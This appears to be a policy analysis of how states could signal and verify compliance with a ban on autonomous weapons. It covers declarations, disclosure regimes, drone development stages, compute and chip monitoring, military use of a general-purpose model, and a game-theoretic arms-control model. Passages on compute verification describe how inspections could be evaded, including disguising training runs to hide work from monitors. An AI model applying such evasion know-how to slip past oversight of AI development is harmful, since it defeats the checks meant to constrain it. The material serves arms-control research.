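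**Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. CSET's examples include policy statements on AI and votes in international bodies. A defence minister might promise parliament and the country's allies that its drones will never select people as targets. Breaking the promise could lead to the minister's dismissal or the loss of an ally's cooperation, but only if somebody finds out. Engineers can switch on this kind of targeting in secret, so the consequences may be minor until the war is well under way.

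**Sunk costs** are costs the sender pays at the start, whatever happens later, such as the cost of a large site for testing AI systems. A state that spends heavily on testing its weapons shows that it wants them to be reliable. But a state that planned to use autonomous weapons would also want a good test site, so this cost resembles the flat fee in the example. Cuts may be more informative than spending. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its operational testing office's funding by two-thirds. A rival could reasonably read that as a sign that the Pentagon cares less about caution than its policy papers suggest.

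**Installment costs** arise in the future, often repeatedly. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. For weapons, a state might agree to install Gubrud and Altmann's sealed recorders on its control consoles and to receive inspectors every year. Installment costs seem to suit a ban best, because a state that later decided to cheat would have to either keep admitting inspectors or warn other states by refusing them.

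**Reducible costs** are also paid at the start, but the state sending the signal can recover some of them later. CSET mentions AI models that are easier to interpret and alternative designs for systems that use AI. An army could order drones whose weapons-release circuits are physically separate from the navigation software, as Mittelsteadt proposes. These drones would cost more to develop but might be cheaper to test and approve. An army that secretly rewired them would lose any savings.

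Observers can also misread signals, as CSET acknowledges, especially if officials and companies in the same country send conflicting ones. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, suggests that such misreadings are common. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and vivid events, while intelligence services mostly looked at military capabilities. If the same holds for AI weapons, intelligence analysts would focus on drones, which look the same whatever their owner intends.

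### The dispute over knowing intentions

Some scholars of international relations doubt that any of these signals is enough to establish a state's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals them. On this view, a peaceful state can seldom prove its intentions safely, because giving up enough weapons to convince a rival would leave it exposed. A smaller gesture would be safe, but an aggressor could safely make it too. Great powers therefore keep arming against each other, and Rosato expects the United States and China to do so (*Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Belfer Center).

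In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato tests the argument on periods that other historians describe as trusting, including relations between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906. He finds that in every case the two sides remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd take the opposite view, that a state can reveal peaceful aims through restraint. They were among the scholars who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Kydd had argued earlier that a useful concession is small enough for a peaceful state to risk but too large for an aggressive one to accept. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Supporters of Glaser and Kydd's view often cite his announcement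 because a government planning to invade the West would hardly have given up those forces.

The end of the Cold War offers evidence both for and against the idea that a state can show what it intends. Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet tank forces helped persuade Western governments that an attack was unlikely, but his government was still running a secret biological weapons programme in those years. Although the cuts were good evidence about tanks, they gave almost no evidence about biological weapons, so a state's restraint with one weapon shows little about its intentions for another.

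The two camps also apply different standards. Rosato asks whether a state can be confident of its rival's intentions, and concludes that it almost never can. Glaser and Kydd ask whether it can learn enough to change its policy. A government that raises its estimate of the chance that a rival is honest from 50% to 80% still sees a one in five chance of deception. It might accept that risk if the rival could hide only a few hundred short-range drones, but probably not if the rival could hide a force capable of winning a war in its first week.

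In Glaser's theory, states can signal peaceful aims through their choice of arms when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Autonomous weapons do not always meet this condition. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles near a base is mostly defensive, but an attack drone can defend a border or help to cross it. A state could still show restraint visibly, for example by buying fewer long-range drones. Other states would then learn something about its general aims but little about its software.

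Intentions can also change. Even if a rival knew one government's plans perfectly, the next government might abandon them, and Rosato's school considers this a decisive reason for caution. The objection is weaker where a signal has lasting physical effects. Finland will need years to rebuild the stock of mines it destroyed, whoever governs it, whereas a decision to leave a drone's autonomous mode switched off does not bind the next government.

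Official statements do not settle arguments about what a state intends. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), critics respond to an article that treated Chinese government statements as evidence of steady intentions. They argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as its power has grown. For a ban on AI weapons, that willingness could matter as much as the goals.

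### The American directive

The United States has disclosed more about its policy than most countries. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

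The directive discloses a procedure but very little about what the Pentagon plans to build. It does not prohibit any type of weapon, although Lawfare reports that many people, even inside the department, believe it does. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, told C4ISRNET that it does not answer the larger question of what the American policy is on human control (*When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons*, 2019).

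American officials have added to the confusion. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. But according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A foreign government would expect quite different things depending on which account it believed.

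Tan notes that the directive is deliberately vague because American officials want the level of human judgement to vary with the situation. But the vagueness makes the directive a weak commitment, because hardly anyone could prove that a given level of judgement was inappropriate. Tan also finds no direct Pentagon statement that the United States is not deploying fully autonomous weapons, though the natural reading of the directive is that it does not currently authorise offensive ones.

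Outsiders can't check the reviews either. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Perhaps no weapon had qualified, or officials had waived the review, which the directive allows for urgent military need.

Congress's auditors provide better evidence, because the Pentagon does not control what they publish. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office released a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The survey shows how far practice can depart from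 a published policy, and its findings are credible because they embarrass the Pentagon. However, the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that is separate from the directive.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the existing review process into law and require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. Liang describes the bill's path through Congress as uncertain. A statute would be a stronger commitment than a directive, because a president would need Congress to undo it.

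Meanwhile the Pentagon is sending signals in the other direction. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts in Congress. In a separate memo, Hegseth asks lawyers to complete their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A rival would probably give a new four-star command more weight than a phrase about appropriate judgement, though none of this proves that the United States would break a ban it had signed.

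### Declarations that many states have joined

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners. Russia and China had not. The endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

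The signatories promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. Each decides for itself what is appropriate, and no international body examines what it publishes. A state could therefore endorse the declaration and keep every document in the table above secret. The declaration's standing in late 2026 is unclear because the United States, its main sponsor, has stopped supporting similar texts. It voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025 and declined to join a declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

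The A Coruña text came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from each earlier summit. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the A Coruña text, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not China or the United States.

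The text contains 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. States are to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", so a state that cites national security can withhold any of this information without departing from the text. Nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

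The fall in signatures may mean that the promise had become more demanding. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If so, a signature in 2026 is slightly more informative about a state's intentions than one in 2024. But several delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe, which is unrelated to any state's plans for drones. Ukraine signed and still went on developing weapons that find their own targets, which shows how little the principles require. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of being the only ones to accept them.

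### Promises between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement gave no details of how either side's command systems work, and neither side could check the other's, because these systems are among the most secret.

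The Lima statement also required no sacrifice from either side, because neither leader had any obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. It is believable mainly for that reason. Armies similarly find it easy to renounce weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement. The Senate committee's bill would go further by prohibiting the US military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

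Talks in 2026 went beyond nuclear weapons. At a White House summit in September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while President Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

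This commitment would be remarkable if it were in writing, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. The word "major" could exclude almost every drone strike. With no agreed text, either government could later deny having promised anything, so breaking the promise would have almost no consequences.

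### Annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The longest trial of voluntary disclosure has taken place under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and in 1991 they expanded the reporting forms. Each state is asked to report its high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws, and any offensive or defensive work since 1946. A small UN office in Geneva has collected and distributed the reports since 2007, but it has no mandate to check them.

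Many members have never filed regularly. In the early 2010s about 70 of some 165 members, or roughly 42%, sent a return each year. The share passed half only in the early 2020s. Some governments lack the staff to gather the information, and others have little biological work to report. A missing return is therefore weak evidence of a secret programme, since many states without one also fail to file.

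Some states that filed returns concealed their weapons programmes. From 1987, the Soviet Union submitted returns that hid its offensive programme. Russia admitted in its 1992 return that the programme had existed, but American and British officials considered the account incomplete, and the US State Department has complained for years that later returns do not show what became of the weapons work. South Africa did not disclose Project Coast, the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological programme, in its 1993 return. The United States and Britain protested privately the next year, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission exposed much of the programme in 1998.

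The United States also left work out of its returns. In September 2001, New York Times reporters revealed that the government had built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see how easily terrorists could do it. The government regarded the unlisted project as defensive. An omission like this might be innocent, but a rival state that discovers it can't easily confirm that.

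In these cases the decisive information came from defectors, intelligence services, journalists or a domestic inquiry. The returns were still of some use because they put governments on record. Other states can compare a defector's description of a laboratory with what the government declared, and a false entry is harder to explain away than a failure to declare anything.

An annual form on AI weapons would work best if it asked for facts that other governments could check against separate evidence. They could not check a bare promise to keep humans in control this way. A state could list each type of armed drone, the classes of target its software can recognise, the number of trained operators and the dates of its legal reviews. Other governments could then compare the number of operators with the size of the drone fleet, or the list of targets with code from a captured module.

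## Whether outsiders can see how far a programme has come

Other governments can check a declaration about a weapons programme only if they have another way to learn about the programme. They can often observe work on a long-range missile, because engineers have to fire its engines and fly it. An AI weapon also goes through stages, from research and data collection to training, integration, field tests, production and deployment, but several of these need little more than computers and ordinary drones. A rival that notices the work later has less time to respond before breakout.

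### From the laboratory to the front

Research is often the most public stage. Engineers publish papers, companies show products at trade fairs, and governments announce goals. Russia wants its researchers to produce 450 top-level AI conference papers a year by 2030, according to CSIS. Such papers don't show that anyone is building a weapon, because the same methods can find cars in traffic and tanks in a field. CSIS connected one weapon with civilian software through an interview, in which an operator of the Lancet attack drone mentioned a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, advertises software called IRRA for civilian drones that inspect energy sites for faults and map fires and floods. A state could declare its military research projects, but it would have to decide for itself when civilian research becomes military.

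To recognise enemy vehicles, software needs many pictures of them from different angles and in different weather. An army collects such pictures whenever it flies reconnaissance drones, so outsiders see nothing unusual. They can sometimes infer afterwards that the pictures were collected. Russia's improved Lancet drone can reportedly aim at weak points on many kinds of Ukrainian and Western equipment, and CSIS reasons that its maker must have gathered extensive pictures of them. A state could declare the kinds of object in its collection, but other governments would struggle to tell whether the list was complete.

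To train a recognition program, a computer adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels people have given the pictures. This can happen almost anywhere. Russia's Kronshtadt Group offers a system, Mushtra-E, that retrains recognition programs on an army's own footage, and one version is for tactical units in the field. A state could declare its main training sites and let inspectors visit them, but a unit can retrain its drones near the front without a laboratory that satellites could photograph.

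Engineers then install the program on the drone's computer and connect it to the flight controls. The trade in parts is the most visible trace of this work. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, including processors, memory and sensors, and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. But many of these parts are ordinary goods. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells Jetson Orin modules to students, developers and startups (*Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*), so a customs officer who counted the modules could not tell which would end up in weapons.

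Altmann models declarations at this stage on European agreements on conventional forces, under which states exchange photographs of each type of major weapon. States could exchange photographs of each type of remotely controlled weapon and also declare its size. Observers at exercises and bases could then recognise the declared types and notice an undeclared one, but they would still not know what software the weapons carried.

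Field tests take place outdoors, where satellites, radar and radio receivers may detect them. If a drone turned towards vehicles while receiving no radio signal, an intelligence service might suspect that it was selecting targets itself. But a drone that follows a programmed route or is controlled through an optical fibre also flies without a radio link, and a test of navigation under jamming would look much like a test of autonomous targeting until the drone attacked. A state could announce its tests and invite observers, but it would choose which operating mode they saw.

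Production is easier to follow, because contracts, factory buildings and deliveries of motors give some idea of how many drones a state is making. But the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, began in the garages of volunteer engineers. It was first reported in battle in May 2024, and the state later paid for mass production. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, according to CSIS. Every mass-produced version can finish an attack on a target that its operator has marked, but its software follows shapes that stand out and does not recognise types of vehicle. A state that honestly declared its stock of Molniyas would therefore reveal the size of its drone force but little about its progress towards autonomy.

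Once a weapon is used in war, the enemy can examine the wrecks, but in peacetime there are none. Ukrainian engineers could date the removal of the V2U drone's modem to within a few months by comparing drones from the summer and autumn of 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone also carried a 128-gigabyte drive of images for navigation. Recovered software suggested that Russia was working on a courier version.

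Outsiders can also overestimate a programme if they believe its publicity. Kronshtadt began promoting drone swarms in 2021, with one large aircraft directing up to ten small ones. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded such swarms, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen them. Because Russia readily uses half-finished weapons in combat, CSIS concluded that the swarms had probably never got beyond a concept. Analysts could not reason this way about a country at peace, where a swarm nobody has seen might not exist or might be in a hangar.

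### Whether large trials would give a programme away

An army has good reason to test an autonomous weapon before relying on it. If the trials have to be large, its rivals might notice them, which would help in monitoring a ban. This argument is strongest for weapons that must work together in large numbers, such as a thousand drones that divide targets among themselves. An army would want to see them do so at least once before relying on them, and a flight of that size would be hard to hide.

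For a single drone, the number of trials depends on how many mistakes the army will accept. Suppose its engineers want to be 95% confident that the drone chooses a wrong target less than once in a thousand attempts. They would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 3,000. If they would accept one mistake in ten, 29 would be enough. A careful army would therefore leave many more traces than a reckless one, which is the opposite of what a treaty body would want.

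Many of these trials do not require a flight. Engineers can play recorded video to the program and compare its choices with those of the pilot who flew the mission. They can also install it on ordinary piloted drones, where it logs what it would have attacked but takes no action. An observer would see only a piloted drone. These methods don't test everything, because a drone that steers itself will record different views from a piloted one, but the remaining flight tests could be few and look routine.

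Simulation further reduces the number of real test flights needed. A computer can draw a tank in fog, in snow or under a camouflage net, and fly a virtual drone at it thousands of times overnight. But programs that perform well on artificial pictures often do worse on real ones, so an army that relied on simulation alone would be taking a considerable risk.

War has probably weakened the argument more, because an army at war can test its weapons on the enemy. CSIS reports that Russia kept revising the V2U in combat despite civilian casualties. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Drones also change too quickly for long trials. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned drone was obsolete within three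 months. The team later began tests in Ukraine of a navigation system that works without radio or satellite signals, so even developers from a country at peace can test their systems in another country's war.

Without a war to test in, a state would probably need some outdoor trials before it trusted a large force of autonomous drones. Its rivals might notice those trials and grow suspicious, but they could seldom prove that the drones were choosing their own targets.

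### Counting chips and watching data centres

The most developed research on observing AI programmes deals with large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Software can fit on a memory card, but thousands of chips are harder to hide because they need a building, a power supply and cooling, and only a few factories can make them.

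*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes starting by locating AI chips. States would declare their data centres, and inspectors would count a sample of the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Existing chips would be harder to find, because there were already millions of them and no central record. Satellites can spot large construction sites but are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from another kind.

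Chips could also help to prove where they are. A server would send a chip a signal and time the reply, which takes longer the farther away the chip is. Each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. One method is to repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Another is to restrict the cables so that a group of, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with other chips. The group could still be used to answer users' questions in text, but many such groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart also describe placing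 a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

Their estimates of readiness, from November 2024, vary widely:

| Method | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Less than a year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Less than a year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and fences | Less than two years |
| Location checks by timing signals | Two to four years |
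| Chips or packaging that reveal tampering | One to five years |
| Secure processor beside each chip, in a simple version that proves location | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |

These estimates assume strong political support. Scher and Thiergart also consider how to confirm that the model a state submits for safety tests is the one it uses. Existing chips can run such tests without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but perhaps not securely enough to resist a major power. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, although physical access for inspectors could often substitute for missing technology.

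Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts as well as earlier research. They divide the problem into checking that a state's declared computing is what it claims and follows the rules, and checking that it has no large-scale computing it did not declare. They then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

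| Layer | How it would work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved system software and records traces of its work for confidential analysis | Designs that can resist a hostile state; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable taps, methods of analysis and small trusted data centres |
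| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signs, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for the total | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations through protected channels | Little new technology, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little new technology, but some people lie well |
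| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already possible, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such a system, and that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon. Until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. It would also choose the form of cheating that inspectors were least likely to detect. If they had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build the data centre.

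Researchers have begun to test parts of this. *FLOP around and find out*, a post on an online forum, describes a program that estimates the size of a training run from power use, memory activity and the traffic between chips. The post reports a typical error of about 10% on sample runs. When its author tried to disguise the runs, the typical error rose to about 25%, and the most successful disguise hid 41% of the work. Errors of this size may be tolerable for a treaty that limits very large runs, because the limit could include a safety margin.

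Outsiders already estimate some of these quantities without inspections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of five leading developers. Inspectors would have to look well beyond those companies, which together probably accounted for less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The inspectors' workload would also grow quickly. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

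### How much computing a drone needs

Researchers measure AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, the computer performs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would set low limits on this number to prevent AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also forbid keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000.

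The Russian V2U, a real weapon, gives a sense of how far these limits reach. It reportedly runs a version of YOLOv5, a free object-recognition program from Ultralytics, according to CSIS. The small version of YOLOv5 needs 17.0 billion operations to examine one picture, according to a copy of Ultralytics' documentation. Ultralytics' standard training recipe runs the program 300 times through COCO, a public collection with about 118,000 training photographs.

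Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula for the total. For each picture, the computer calculates an answer and then works out how to correct its errors, which takes about twice as many operations again. Training therefore takes about

17.0 × 10⁹ × 3 × 300 × 118,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and produced Grok 4, a general-purpose model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

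| Training run or limit | Operations | Ratio to the drone program | Gap in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLOv5 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring starts | 10²² | About 5,500 | 3.7 |
| Ban starts | 10²⁴ | About 550,000 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 280 million | 8.4 |

Grok 4 is 2.7 powers of ten above the proposed ban's threshold and the drone program is 5.7 below it, a gap of 8.4. A newer model may have widened the gap to almost nine. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for that model, which it identifies as probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

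Nobody outside Russia knows exactly how its developers trained the V2U's software, so the calculation is only a guide, but even large errors would not change the conclusion. The biggest version of YOLOv5 takes about eight days to train on a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, according to Ultralytics. Even at the chip's top speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which monitoring would start. If an army trained the small version on ten million pictures instead of 118,000, it would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. It could avoid most of this work by starting from the trained version that Ultralytics gives away.

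A lower limit would not solve the problem. One H100 working at a tenth of its top speed could complete the small training run in about five hours. To catch it, inspectors would have to monitor universities, small companies and people with gaming computers. Many of them train such programs for ordinary reasons. *Replication Study and Benchmarking of Real-Time Object Detection Models* (2024), for example, reports retraining four kinds from scratch to check earlier results. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to thousands of chips to avoid such intrusion, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Scher and Thiergart leave autonomous weapons to other researchers.

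A country can therefore be far behind in general-purpose AI and still build autonomous weapons. Under its AI strategy, Russia aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030. Using the whole country's capacity at 0.073 exaflops, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 200 years, but training the small drone program would take only about 25 seconds. These figures are rough, because computers perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

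Compute monitoring could catch a state that secretly trained its own large model, perhaps to plan operations, analyse intelligence or find flaws in an enemy's software. It would almost certainly miss the recognition programs in attack drones, mines and automatic guns. It might catch a programme that trained swarms in simulated battles, if the simulations used enough computing. It could also miss a military system built on somebody else's model, because adapting a model takes far less computing than training a large one from scratch. According to CSIS, Russia adapts models that American, French and Chinese companies have released for anyone to download, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

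### General-purpose models and the Maven system

Even inspectors who knew every chip and document used in a large training run could not tell from them whether an army would use the model. A company trains a general-purpose model on text, pictures and code, and customers decide later how to use it. Anthropic's Claude can write a marketing email, and the US military used the same model in its war with Iran, as The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) points out.

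The US military used Claude inside the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven analyses satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence. According to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, it proposes targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance. It also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past results, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. By 6 April, US forces had reportedly hit 13,000 targets (The Next Web, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026), or about 340 a day since the Iran war began on 28 February.

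These reports describe what Maven does as a whole. Because Maven also contains other AI tools, the reports don't establish which tasks Claude performed. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The Business Times, mentioned intelligence assessments, target identification and the simulation of battle scenarios. Claude might have proposed places to attack, or it might have summarised reports for analysts who did. The Business Times noted in March that nobody had disclosed Claude's role and nobody was obliged to.

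On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, but he thought the military had respected the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he cannot know this without knowing how the model was used.

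A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that outdated targeting data might explain the strike, according to New York Times reporting cited in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*. That would not settle whether AI contributed, because old data can lead to errors whether a person or a program uses it. An investigator would need to know who or what used the data, whether the system flagged it as old, and what the officer who approved the strike saw.

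In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to track American naval forces, compile targeting material and look for weaknesses in ships' systems (Schuler 2026, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*). The company could presumably observe that user's activity through its own service, but it had no access to what the US military did with Claude in Maven. A developer may therefore be a useful source on customers it can monitor, but a poor one on the armed forces whose conduct matters most to a treaty.

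Inspectors would have to observe a general-purpose model at work to learn how an army uses it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping every copy inside secure data centres and monitoring those closely, which works only if no copy has already left them. Baker and colleagues think that network taps and security features in chips might make it possible to monitor even small deployments of an advanced model, but much of that technology does not exist yet. The army would also have to allow the equipment into Maven, which handles secret intelligence and lists of targets. Inspectors could then use the logs to see what Claude proposed, what the officers changed and how long they took to approve each strike.

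## What disclosure costs a state

Inspectors who read the Maven logs to see how officers approved each strike would also learn what American satellites can detect, how the software ranks targets and which munitions were running low. An enemy with this information could hide its forces better and pick a good moment to attack. In this transparency-security trade-off, information that proves compliance may also help an adversary to attack or to catch up. A state that intends to keep a ban may therefore refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance.

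### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something valuable. B can arm, and A wants to prevent it. They repeat these steps until B has new arms or a conflict breaks out:

1. A either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of what they are disputing.
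2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If B has invested, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B is open.

In an arms control deal, A offers B a larger share and B does not arm. B will keep the deal only if cheating is likely enough to cost it the larger share. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement:

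δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wₙ − V) − k.

The left side is what B risks by cheating. S is the value the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, and A can offer this value to B as a reward. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since A then sees the new arms, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is what B hopes to gain. Wₙ is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms, and V is what B would have left after A punished it. The factor δ is slightly below 1 because later rounds count for less.

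A must also prefer the deal to exploiting what its inspectors have learned. This is the security requirement:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λWₙ + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Wₒ is what A can expect from a conflict while B is open to inspectors. The other terms on the left are what B can expect if it expels the inspectors and starts to arm, where V₀ is B's payoff if the attempt fails. The right side is the total the two states could share by staying at peace. If their alternatives to the deal add up to more than that total, no division can satisfy both.

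More access raises both τ and Wₒ. A deal is therefore possible only if the least monitoring that would keep B from cheating (τ_min) is no more than the most that would not lead A to attack or rearm (τ_max).

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let δ be 0.99, so that lasting peace is worth 100 to the two states together. A conflict now would leave A with 60 and B with 30, and destroy the other 10. With new arms, B could expect 70. Each attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success. The transparency requirement is then

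0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.99 × 0.1 × (70 − 30) − 1,

which holds if A has at least a 22% chance of detecting each attempt. So low a figure is enough because B would usually have to try many times.

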